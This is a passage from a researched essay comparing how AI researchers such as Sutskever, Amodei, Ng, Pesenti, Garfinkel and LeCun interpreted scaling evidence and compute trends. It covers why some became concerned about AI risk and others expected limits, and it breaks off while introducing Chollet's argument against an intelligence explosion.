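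In a 2023 MIT Technology Review interview, partly reposted by AIPressRoom as *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, Sutskever said he had not been sure how progress would continue in OpenAI's early days, but that "one doesn't bet against deep learning". Whenever the field hit an obstacle, he said, researchers found a way around it within six months or a year. Ng saw the same obstacle and declined to guess when researchers would overcome it. Scaling curves could not have settled this disagreement in 2015, because the two men had different priors about how quickly researchers solve such problems. Sutskever turned out to be right about this obstacle.

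### When Sutskever began to voice concern

Sutskever believed in large networks before AlexNet in 2012, but he later told MIT Technology Review that any real-world impact had "felt so far away" because computers were so weak.

The first dated sign that Sutskever was interested in AI risk is his name on the list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a conference held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, also attended. Several economists and Google's general counsel were there too, so attending did not mean that a person was alarmed. Sutskever's overview of deep learning, written within days of the conference, ends with a few remarks about the future, none of them about risk.

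An open letter followed on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research on making AI do what people want and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control. Sutskever and Hinton signed it, but so did LeCun, so a signature is little evidence of alarm.

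Sutskever did not bring up risk in the August interview with Beyer. Later that year he helped found OpenAI, whose stated mission is to make sure that human-level AI benefits everyone. *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever on Preparing for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated Emerj interview from his time as OpenAI's research director, touches on how to make progress safely, but the interviewer complained that Sutskever "held his cards close to his chest".

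Sutskever's statements from 2023 are much clearer. In April he said at Stanford that AI would one day be so capable that releasing models openly would be "obviously irresponsible". He did not think models had reached that level yet, and said competition was still the main reason for keeping them closed. In May he, Hinton and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety (2023) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) reported that by October his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue.

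Sutskever's trust in scale did not lead directly to public warnings. He trusted in scale by 2012, took an interest in the debate about risk by January 2015 and was publicly alarmed by 2023. He could have been privately alarmed for years before that, since people often say less in public than they believe, especially in senior posts.

### His co-authors and the leaders of Google's AI research

Hinton saw the AlexNet results at the same time as Sutskever but did not become publicly alarmed until 2023. It is harder to tell whether Krizhevsky, Vinyals and Le were alarmed. None of them was on the Puerto Rico participant list or among the letter's prominent signatories, but this is not evidence that they were unconcerned, because those names were a small selection from the more than 8,000 people who signed.

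Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, wrote while answering questions on Reddit on 11 August 2016 that he was not worried about an AI apocalypse, which he considered "a completely made-up fear" (The Lowdown Blog, 2016). He was more concerned about the lack of diversity among AI researchers. According to ACS, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, he also had concerns about "AI safety and policy", so he could support work on safety without believing in a catastrophe. Sutskever had worked in his group until 2015, and Amodei had been there more recently, writing about how AI might misbehave.

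In September 2017, John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, said he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" (Fortune, 2017). He thought it "borderline irresponsible" to leap from current systems to superhuman ones.

Few people could see more unpublished results than Dean and Giannandrea, so if access to private results caused alarm, they should have been among the first to worry. Google had a commercial reason to reassure the public, which might explain what they said. But Amodei became interested in safety while working for the same company, so Google's commercial interests don't explain why he and Dean differed unless leaders feel that pressure more than researchers do. That is plausible, but nothing Dean or Giannandrea said can confirm it.

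### Testing Amodei's explanations

Amodei has given three reasons why he saw the importance of scaling when others did not: he looked for a pattern across problems while others concentrated on their own problems, he escaped the academic pressure to be original, and he had beginner's luck. These reasons can be crudely tested against four of the researchers.

| Researcher | New to deep learning? | Looked across many tasks? | Trusted scaling? | Alarmed? |
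|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, working on safety by 2016 |
| Sutskever | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, publicly by 2023 |
| Diamos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of it when he described the result |
| Ng | No | Yes | Yes, where there was labelled data | No |

The first explanation probably applies to many researchers. Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*, discuss how people reacted to GPT-2 in 2019. If its input contained five English sentences with French translations and then a sixth English sentence, it would try to translate the sixth, with terrible results. Amodei's group was thrilled that a network trained only to predict text had picked up the pattern at all, and saw no reason why a larger one would not do better. Others, he says, saw a bot that translated really badly. Both descriptions were accurate, but only Amodei's group was considering how the system might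 improve.

Ng and Dean both looked across many problems and still did not become alarmed. Ng described data and computing power as driving progress in machine learning generally. Baidu had built a platform that let engineers throughout the company use deep learning, and he told Harris that they had applied it to advertising, computer security and predicting a day ahead when a hard disk would fail. Dean's group at Google worked on images, speech and language.

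Amodei's own forecasts were not reliable either, even though he looked across problems. He told Patel that when he first saw GPT-3, he thought it had grasped the essence of language and that adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of effort than making it much larger. Scaling then worked for longer than he had expected, and he says he has been wrong about most things.

The second explanation, that universities reward novelty, has some outside support. Michael Berry, who supervised Amodei's doctorate at Princeton, told Big Technology that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he ever had. But Amodei's interest in teamwork and better technology did not suit a system that rewards individual achievement. Ng's remark that his view was unpopular in academia also fits. However, Sutskever came to trust scale as a doctoral student, under a professor who backed him. And Ng, Dean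 and Giannandrea worked for companies that cared about performance and had plenty of data. Academic incentives may explain why many professors were slow to believe in scaling, but they cannot explain why these three were calm.

Beginner's luck is the easiest of the three to test, because much of the Baidu team was new to the field. Engel had studied materials and Diamos computer engineering. Diamos says that none of them were deep learning researchers, but this is an exaggeration, since Ng, Coates and Catanzaro had all worked on large neural networks before. The newcomers still took the pattern seriously. Amodei told Midha that prior knowledge can be a disadvantage in a young field, and four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had backgrounds in physics. Inexperience may have helped Amodei, but it was not necessary, since experience did not stop Sutskever from believing in scale or Ng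 from recognising the value of data and computing power.

All three explanations concern who came to trust scaling and do little to explain who became alarmed. Amodei and Diamos were both newcomers who had the same data, looked across tasks, and thought the trend led to something like general intelligence. If they differed about danger, it must have been for some other reason.

Early exposure to the argument that capable systems are dangerous by default may explain why Amodei and Sutskever became alarmed. Amodei had met the argument before he joined Baidu, and Sutskever attended a conference on it in Puerto Rico before he helped found OpenAI. But exposure alone was not enough, because Ng had also heard the argument and dismissed it. It is also unclear whether exposure caused their concern, since people who already find an idea plausible are more likely to read about it and attend a conference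 on it. The comparison is consistent with the researchers having different priors about danger, but it cannot show where those priors came from.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The comparison covers so few people that misjudging one of them could change the result. If Diamos was in fact worried, the Baidu group would lose its best example of someone who believed fully in scaling and stayed calm. Most of the people who worked on these systems have never said publicly what they thought the results meant.

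The evidence about the two sides also comes from different periods. Ng, Dean and Giannandrea made their statements between 2015 and 2017, when nobody knew how far scaling would go. Amodei and Diamos mostly describe those years in interviews they gave after ChatGPT came out. Diamos now talks of a recipe for intelligence, but the paper he co-wrote in 2017 was mainly about predicting accuracy. He may have had larger hopes at the time and left them out of a technical paper, or he may have reinterpreted the result after language models succeeded.

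Some of the recollections are wrong or conflict with one another. Diamos dates the 2017 paper to 2016. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would date the memo to 2018. These errors are small, but a year matters in establishing who believed what before the evidence arrived.

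Amodei has given two different accounts of his reaction to reading Ray Kurzweil. He told Patel that the ideas had looked far away. In another interview in 2023, he told Midha that he had felt there was something there and that AI "was really going to go somewhere", though he did not know how to work on it. The first account makes him closer to an ordinary sceptic whom the evidence changed, while in the second he already thought it fairly likely, long before Baidu, that AI would go far. Both could be true of different moments, and after nearly twenty years he may not be able to tell those moments apart.

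A few records from the time are more reliable. Sutskever's overview shows that he trusted large networks in January 2015, and Amodei's safety paper shows that he was concerned by 2016. Jeff Kaufman's notes on his 2017 conversation with Amodei show that Amodei was already connecting scaling with safety. These records show that neither man invented his early views after the fact, though later success may have made them sound more confident.

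Researchers and laboratories also selected each other. Amodei considered starting a company and joining Google before he went to Baidu, and he wanted a technology that could do more than human researchers could. After internal fights broke up the Baidu laboratory, he went first to Google and then to OpenAI, which had aimed at human-level AI from the start, when few people took the idea seriously. Anyone who joined OpenAI in 2016 was therefore likely to take human-level AI more seriously than most. There they saw more results relevant to the question and worked with people who shared their interest.

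Amodei and Sutskever are not independent cases, because Sutskever influenced Amodei's view of scaling. They met just before OpenAI began, and one of the first things Sutskever told Amodei was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei says this persuaded him that the pattern he had seen in speech was general. Both had also worked with Ng early in their careers, Sutskever for a short time in Ng's Stanford group before joining Google, but Ng was not the one who convinced Amodei.

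## One graph of computing power and two opposite conclusions

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, in which Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated how much computing power had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012. The amount used for the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months and grown 300,000-fold. They concluded that work on safety should start at once. A year later Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, cited the same analysis as a reason to expect slower growth. This comparison is clearer than the one between Amodei and Ng at Baidu, because Amodei and Pesenti started from the same published estimate, which Pesenti did not dispute.

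### How Amodei and Hernandez counted

They picked systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

Where they could, they counted the operations. Running one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition. Training costs about three times as much as running the network, because the computer also has to work backwards through it to adjust the weights. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

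1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 90 × 0.75 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations,

a little over 0.005 petaflop/s-days. When a paper gave too little detail for this, they multiplied the number of processors by their top speed and the days of training, and usually assumed that the processors did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, that gives 0.0058. For Deep Speech 2, the two methods gave 0.30 and 0.25.

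They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, but a few points were less certain. Their figure for Google's translation system includes a multiplier of about 32, which was a guess at how much more data the production version had used.

The highest point on the graph was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take five years at 3.4 months each. That is more than elevenfold a year, usually rounded to ten. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, compute would have grown sixfold in the same five years.

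Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most of the results used one to eight chips.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit the efficiency of each one. But the hardware for the largest training runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, and start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI. Amodei and Hernandez did not predict that the trend would last, but they concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. They wrote that even "the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start work on safety and misuse.

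This argument depends on two things: a fair chance that compute keeps growing, and compute making a difference to performance. They were fairly careful about the second, writing that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably "within many current domains" and that it sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of existing methods. An appendix lists important results that had needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, which used about a third as much as Deep Speech 2.

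### Pesenti and the price of an experiment

Pesenti gave one of his first public talks as Facebook's head of AI in July 2019. VentureBeat (2019) reported him as saying that the growing need for compute was "keeping me up at night", and that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. He cited OpenAI's finding of a tenfold increase each year. He said Facebook still saw gains from more compute and would keep using more, but that keeping pace with a tenfold increase every year was "just not possible".

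In December he told *Wired* that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might now be in seven figures, but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that" (Knight 2019). He said the field was going to hit a wall and in many ways already had. He wanted researchers to weigh costs and benefits and get more out of the compute they had. Shortly before the July event, Facebook had announced an example, the poker program Pluribus, which could take on world-class players after training on about $150 of cloud computing.

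Pesenti claimed that spending could not keep growing tenfold a year and that no single experiment would ever cost $100 million or more. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because slower growth could still bring costs to $100 million. Both claims are financial versions of the limits view, though he also had technical doubts and told Knight that AI was very far from human intelligence.

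Amodei and Hernandez would have accepted much of this, since they had also written that cost would limit the trend. But when they looked at a run costing a few million dollars, they saw that richer companies could still spend much more. Pesenti had a budget to manage, and he saw how soon a tenfold annual rise would exhaust it.

### Garfinkel's argument

Pesenti objected that growth would stop. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog that he revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel added that fast growth in compute is bad news about the progress already made. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that human-level AI might be near. Garfinkel thought the opposite conclusion was closer to the natural reading of the trend.

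He reasons that people already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, but learned from OpenAI's graph that the improvement had taken far more compute than they had supposed. If compute was one of the main causes, each unit of it must have produced less progress than they had thought. Such fast growth in compute is also harder to sustain. He concludes that they should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and to be disappointed by how far AI has come by then.

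Suppose AI had gained 30 points on some scale of ability since 2012, all of it from compute, with each tenfold increase in compute adding the same number of points. An observer who believed compute had grown 1,000-fold would conclude that each tenfold increase added 10 points. Compute actually grew 300,000-fold, which is about five and a half tenfold increases, so each one added about 5.5 points. If there is money for three more tenfold increases, the observer should now expect a further gain of about 16 points instead of 30.

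Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields nearly always see a rapid rise in inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry about "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards), the observation that they have developed new drugs at a steady rate while spending exponentially more on research. He thought anyone who treated AI differently should give a clear reason.

Garfinkel sketched such an argument himself in a footnote. Someone could estimate from neuroscience how much compute a machine needs to do what a brain does, show that researchers will have that much before growth stops, and argue that having it is nearly enough to build human-level AI. Faster growth would then bring the expected date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing. He added that even then, the graph would mainly change estimates of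 when human-level AI might arrive, rather than how likely it was to arrive soon by this route.

The argument applies only to people whose estimate of compute was too low. Amodei and others inside the largest laboratories had watched the training runs grow, so they had less to revise when they saw the graph. The argument also holds only if added compute improves abilities at a steady rate. If abilities appear suddenly once a system is large enough, small gains per unit of compute over the last six years are weak evidence about the next six.

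### When the money would run out

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) had already worked out how long the trend could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind's chief had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. At Google's internal prices, the final run probably cost about $3 million.

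Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose between six- and ninefold a year, close to Pesenti's figure. Carey assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Carey estimated that companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, around 2022, and the government in five or six. A small error in combining the two rates makes these dates three to six months too late. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years.

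Brockman had told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware. Carey estimated that private companies would have fallen behind by then.

But Carey also asked how much compute researchers would have by the time the money ran out. The middle estimate for simulating a human brain is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Simulating an 18-year childhood at that speed would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 growth rate, the largest experiment would pass 7 million within 3.5 years, just before companies reached their spending limit. Under a low estimate by Hans Moravec, the childhood would take only 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed. Simulating the whole evolution of the brain was still decades away under any estimate.

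These milestones assume a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, so they are not forecasts of human-level AI. They supply two of the three parts that Garfinkel asked for, but the brain estimates vary so widely that a reader could get almost any date from them. Hernandez commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, and Carey thanked Hernandez for discussions that helped with Carey's own post, so at least one of the people behind the original graph knew of these objections.

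### The rate since 2018

Growth slowed almost at once. The largest system OpenAI announced in the next two years was GPT-3. Its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, counting six per weight for each token of training text, as Amodei and Hernandez would have. That is only twice what AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier. The old trend would have produced an increase of more than 500 times.

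Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the rate in OpenAI's graph, someone would have trained a model of that size by early 2021. Grok 4 came close to Carey's middle estimate for a human childhood about seven years after the post, instead of three and a half.

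*Trends in AI* estimates that costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates 2.4-fold. The table applies both rates, and Pesenti's tenfold rate, to a 2019 run that cost $1 million, the smallest seven-figure sum.

| Year | Growing tenfold a year | Growing 3.5-fold a year | Growing 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2021 | $100 million | $12 million | $6 million |
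| 2023 | $10 billion | $150 million | $33 million |
| 2025 | $1 trillion | $1.8 billion | $190 million |
| 2026 | $10 trillion | $6.4 billion | $460 million |

Ten trillion dollars is about half of US GDP in 2018, so Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year.

### The ceiling

Pesenti was wrong that nobody could afford a nine-figure training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which by July 2026 had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The 2.4-fold column fits this record much better than the 3.5-fold one.

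It is harder to judge whether any training run has cost a billion dollars, because the answer depends on how the cost is measured. Poleg's chart spreads the price of the hardware over its working life and counts only the share each run uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, instead price training as if the company rented its processors at $1.50 to $3 an hour and ran them at 15% to 35% of their top speed. Their method gives a cost of about $600 million to $2.8 billion for Grok 4. That run may therefore have passed a billion dollars at rental prices, though not on Poleg's measure. Epoch AI, extending the trend in its own cost estimates, expected the largest runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027.

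The word "experiment" is also ambiguous, since Pesenti could have meant one training run or everything it takes to produce a model. A final training run follows many smaller trials, and Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development but only about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. Pesenti's limit has been exceeded on either reading, but it was exceeded earlier on the broader one.

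Companies turned out to have much more money for compute than Pesenti allowed for. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, who now pay for much of it. In 2019 no laboratory had a product that brought in so much money, so a limit based on the research budgets of the time was a reasonable guess. Carey's ceiling of $20 billion has held so far, but no known run has come near enough to test it, and the trend slowed long before spending on a run reached that level.

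Garfinkel was right that the growth of compute would slow, but progress has not slowed. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for older, non-reasoning models. By his own logic this is good news, because if compute grew more slowly than the graph suggested and systems still improved quickly, each unit of compute produced more improvement than he had feared.

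Progress may also have come from something other than more compute. Pesenti's forecast assumed that compute would remain a main driver and that nothing major would change, but reasoning models were a major change. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have fitted under Pesenti's ceiling. Anthropic told the AI writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that it cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Pesenti's advice to get more out of each unit of compute has held up better than his forecast of what companies could pay.

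### What the readers disagreed about

Amodei, Pesenti, Garfinkel and Carey all accepted the reported growth rate and agreed that it could not last indefinitely, but they differed over which questions it raised. Amodei and Hernandez asked whether anyone could rule out several more years of growth, and thought a fair chance of it was enough to justify preparing. Pesenti asked what a company could pay for, and Garfinkel asked how much progress the added compute had produced. Their three answers were sensible and compatible with one another.

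This is good evidence that interpretation matters, since the graph was public and unequal access can hardly explain why people read it differently. Prior beliefs could also explain the difference, because someone who already expected machines to match the brain at a certain size would naturally ask how soon they would reach it. Incentives may have contributed too. *AI and Compute* ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI, which needed people and money for larger experiments, while Pesenti had to get more out of a fixed budget. In remarks quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he said he did not need to overhype AI "to justify the existence of my team".

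Like the error curves, the graph provides no evidence about whether powerful systems are dangerous. In their post, Amodei and Hernandez moved from the chance of rapid progress to the need for safety work without arguing that capable systems are likely to cause harm otherwise. Pesenti could have learned in 2019 that the limit he expected would not hold and still had no new reason for alarm. If the money had run out in 2022, people who were already afraid of AI could have simply concluded that they had more time.

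## Statements from the time: why LeCun and others expected limits

Pesenti expected the money to run out. LeCun, his colleague at Facebook, thought the field lacked a way for machines to learn how the world works by watching it, and that more money would not supply one. He was already making this argument in 2015, three years before OpenAI trained its first large language model, so his early statements help to separate the limits he foresaw from those he described only after language models had succeeded.

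### Too little information in labels and rewards

In *Deep Learning*, a review published in *Nature* in May 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton said they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals discover most of the structure of the world by observing it, not by being told the name of every object. Bengio and Hinton later became alarmed, even though they had agreed with LeCun about what was missing.

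LeCun gave his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *L'apprentissage Profond*, in February 2016. One slide showed that leading networks' error rate on ImageNet, with five guesses per image, had fallen from 15% in 2012 to 5.7% in 2015, and he concluded that image and speech recognition now worked. But he thought truly intelligent machines were still far off, partly because the usual kinds of training give a network little information.

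| Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits |

LeCun compared the kinds of learning to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. An ImageNet label picks out one of 1,000 categories, which takes just under 10 bits. The 1.2 million labels therefore carry about 12 million bits, while AlexNet had about 60 million weights. LeCun argued that people could not supply enough labels for a network with billions of weights, and that reinforcement learning would take too many trials. He thought only unsupervised learning could provide enough information, but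 said researchers did not know how to do it "(or even formulate it)".

The number of bits in the labels does not strictly limit what a network can learn, since AlexNet worked very well with fewer bits of labels than weights. LeCun later said his biggest surprise in deep learning was that gigantic networks could learn from relatively little data, against the advice of every textbook. His argument is stronger as a reason to look for a richer source of training than as proof that labels would fail.

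In the lecture, LeCun also estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> simple operations a second, while a $3,000 graphics processor managed 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Because the brain's connections are complicated, he guessed that the true gap was about a factor of a million, which would take 30 years of Moore's law to close, or until around 2045. But he added on his slide that "compute power is not the whole story". His comparison used a single processor, so it left out how much computing power companies could gain by buying more of them. Within two years, Facebook was training one network on hundreds of processors.

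LeCun wanted machines to learn by predicting video. To predict what happens next, a machine would have to learn that objects persist, move independently and fall. He and two colleagues had trained a network to predict up to eight video frames from the previous four to eight, but the predictions were blurry.

The blur comes from training a network to reduce its squared error when the future is uncertain. Suppose a person in a video is equally likely to turn her head to position −1 or +1. A prediction of +1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1 every time, even though her head will never be there. Training therefore pushes the network towards the average of all possible futures, which is blurry even when each possible future is sharp.

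### How much practice machines needed

By 2019 LeCun was calling his approach self-supervised learning. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that year that the word "unsupervised" made the public imagine machines learning with nobody in charge. His main evidence was now how much practice machines needed. The best methods of one common type of reinforcement learning took about 80 hours to play Atari games as well as a person does after about 15 minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar became better than people at the strategy game StarCraft, but only after the equivalent of 200 years of play against itself, and only on a single map. A car trained this way would have to run off cliffs many times before it learned to avoid them.

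Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without an accident. LeCun attributed this to the world model they start with, a learned internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. Babies know by eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall, so a learner driver can predict, without trying it, that a car driven off a cliff would fall.

The comparison is strong evidence that machines starting from nothing learn inefficiently. It is weaker evidence about how they learn after a long period of general training, which the driver gets in childhood. LeCun himself proposed testing this by training a system on a huge amount of unlabelled data, then counting how many labelled examples it needed for a new task. He hoped that a medical task that took a million examples might take about 100. A year later GPT-3 did something similar with text, picking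 up new tasks from a few worked examples.

LeCun also doubted that Transformers could reason well. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a single pass, and he was not convinced that making them larger would solve this. He did not claim to know how far away human-level AI was. He compared the obstacles to a mountain range where he could see the first peak, learning world models by observation, but could not tell whether there were 50 more behind it.

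### GPT-3 and the moon

LeCun made his best-known argument for the limits of scaling in a Facebook post on 27 October 2020, five months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) reported that he called the model entertaining and perhaps mildly useful for creative work, but poor at answering questions and holding a conversation. He wrote that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". He added that the planes might break altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

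As evidence, he cited tests by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. GPT-3 could find information in long documents and help with simple tasks such as booking appointments. But it overlooked a patient's 6 pm deadline in one exchange, made basic errors in diagnosis, and gave reckless mental health advice. Nabla concluded that the model was nowhere near ready to help significantly in healthcare.

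The tests were a good reason to keep GPT-3 out of hospitals, and OpenAI had warned against using it there. But they were weak support for LeCun's larger claim, because one model's mistakes do not show whether a bigger model would make them too. An aeroplane cannot reach the moon because its wings and engines need air. LeCun needed an equally good reason why learning to predict text would stop bringing improvements, and that reason had to fit with the method's success so far.

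### Why GPT models troubled his argument

GPT models were trained with self-supervised learning, which LeCun had said the field needed. He saw their success as evidence that the method worked, but not that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. In January 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the method had been "unbelievably successful" with text and less so with images, and that nobody had really made it work with video.

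LeCun thought the difference lay in how a machine can represent uncertainty. To fill in the missing word in "the cat is chasing the ___ in the kitchen", a network can give each of about 100,000 words a probability and put most of it on "mouse" and a few alternatives, so it never has to average them. Video has too many possible frames to list this way. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. He said researchers had no idea how to properly represent the plausible futures in so large a space.

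He drew this distinction before GPT-3, so he did not invent it to explain that model away. The blurry video predictions date from 2015, and in 2019 he gave the same account of why words were easier. He had predicted the difficulty with video in advance, but he made an exception for text only after Google's language model BERT had succeeded by learning to fill in missing words. In 2016, he had said that nobody knew how to do unsupervised learning, with no exception for text.

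Lex Fridman pressed LeCun on this in March 2024, in an exchange quoted in the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Fridman said that if he had applied LeCun's opinions three years earlier, he would not have predicted that language models would do so well. LeCun replied that they demonstrated the power of self-supervised learning, which he had advocated for years. He also said that it "was a surprise" how much more the models understood about language once they were very large. Such a surprise is normally a reason to expect more from further scaling, unless text was a special case.

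LeCun's case for treating text as special also relied on quantities of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same interview, he says that a large model reads about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 million bytes a second:

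16,000 × 3,600 × 20 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes,

or about 50 times as much. He concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and handling the world, and that language carries too little information to build a full world model.

The ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the nerve. The *Highlights* post found a figure about ten times lower, which would reduce the child's advantage from 50 times to about five, and noted that the amount of useful information was probably far smaller than the byte count. Two seconds of staring at a wall can deliver more bytes than a textbook but teach much less. Another difficulty is that people born blind reach normal intelligence without any of this visual data. LeCun has a partial answer, because he thought touch carried about as much information as sight.

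### A design built around world models

LeCun set out an alternative in the 2022 interview and, that June, in a paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is a world model, which can be written as

s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>),

where s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, a<sub>t</sub> is an action, and f predicts the state that will follow. To plan, the machine imagines a sequence of actions, runs f forward to see where they lead, and works out the sequence with the lowest cost. Engineers have steered rockets in roughly this way since the 1960s, but they wrote most of f by hand. LeCun wanted machines to learn it by watching the world.

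Part of the cost is built in, like pain or hunger in an animal. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. LeCun told Fridman that if he pinched Fridman's arm, Fridman would pull away the next time the hand approached, because his critic would have learned to predict the pain.

To avoid blurry predictions, the design does not try to predict every dot of a video. An encoder turns the present scene x and the later scene y into short lists of numbers, and a predictor tries to get from one list to the other. Training reduces

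‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖<sup>2</sup>,

so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as the texture of a carpet that the camera has not yet reached. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the prediction perfect and useless, so training needs an additional rule to prevent this. LeCun called the method a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA.

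LeCun's design still lacked a way for machines to learn to plan at several levels of detail. A person travelling from his New York office to Paris first decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up, and never plans the whole trip as muscle movements. LeCun said in 2022 that he had no idea how to make machines learn such levels of planning for themselves, and in 2024 that nobody really knew. His design was therefore a research programme missing a major part, while language models were already working products.

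By March 2024 LeCun was advising anyone interested in human-level AI to "abandon the idea of generative AI". He said that ten years of trying to learn about the visual world by predicting missing parts of images and video had been essentially a complete failure. A month earlier, however, OpenAI had shown Sora, which could generate up to a minute of sharp video from a written description. Such a generator produces one plausible future at a time, which avoids the blur caused by averaging many. That weakens LeCun's claim that nobody knew how to handle so many possibilities, but a convincing video does not show that a machine can predict the results of its own actions well enough to plan.

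### Chollet on skill and intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, expected limits for a different reason. His November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* answered a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same, so that machine intelligence would soon far exceed ours.

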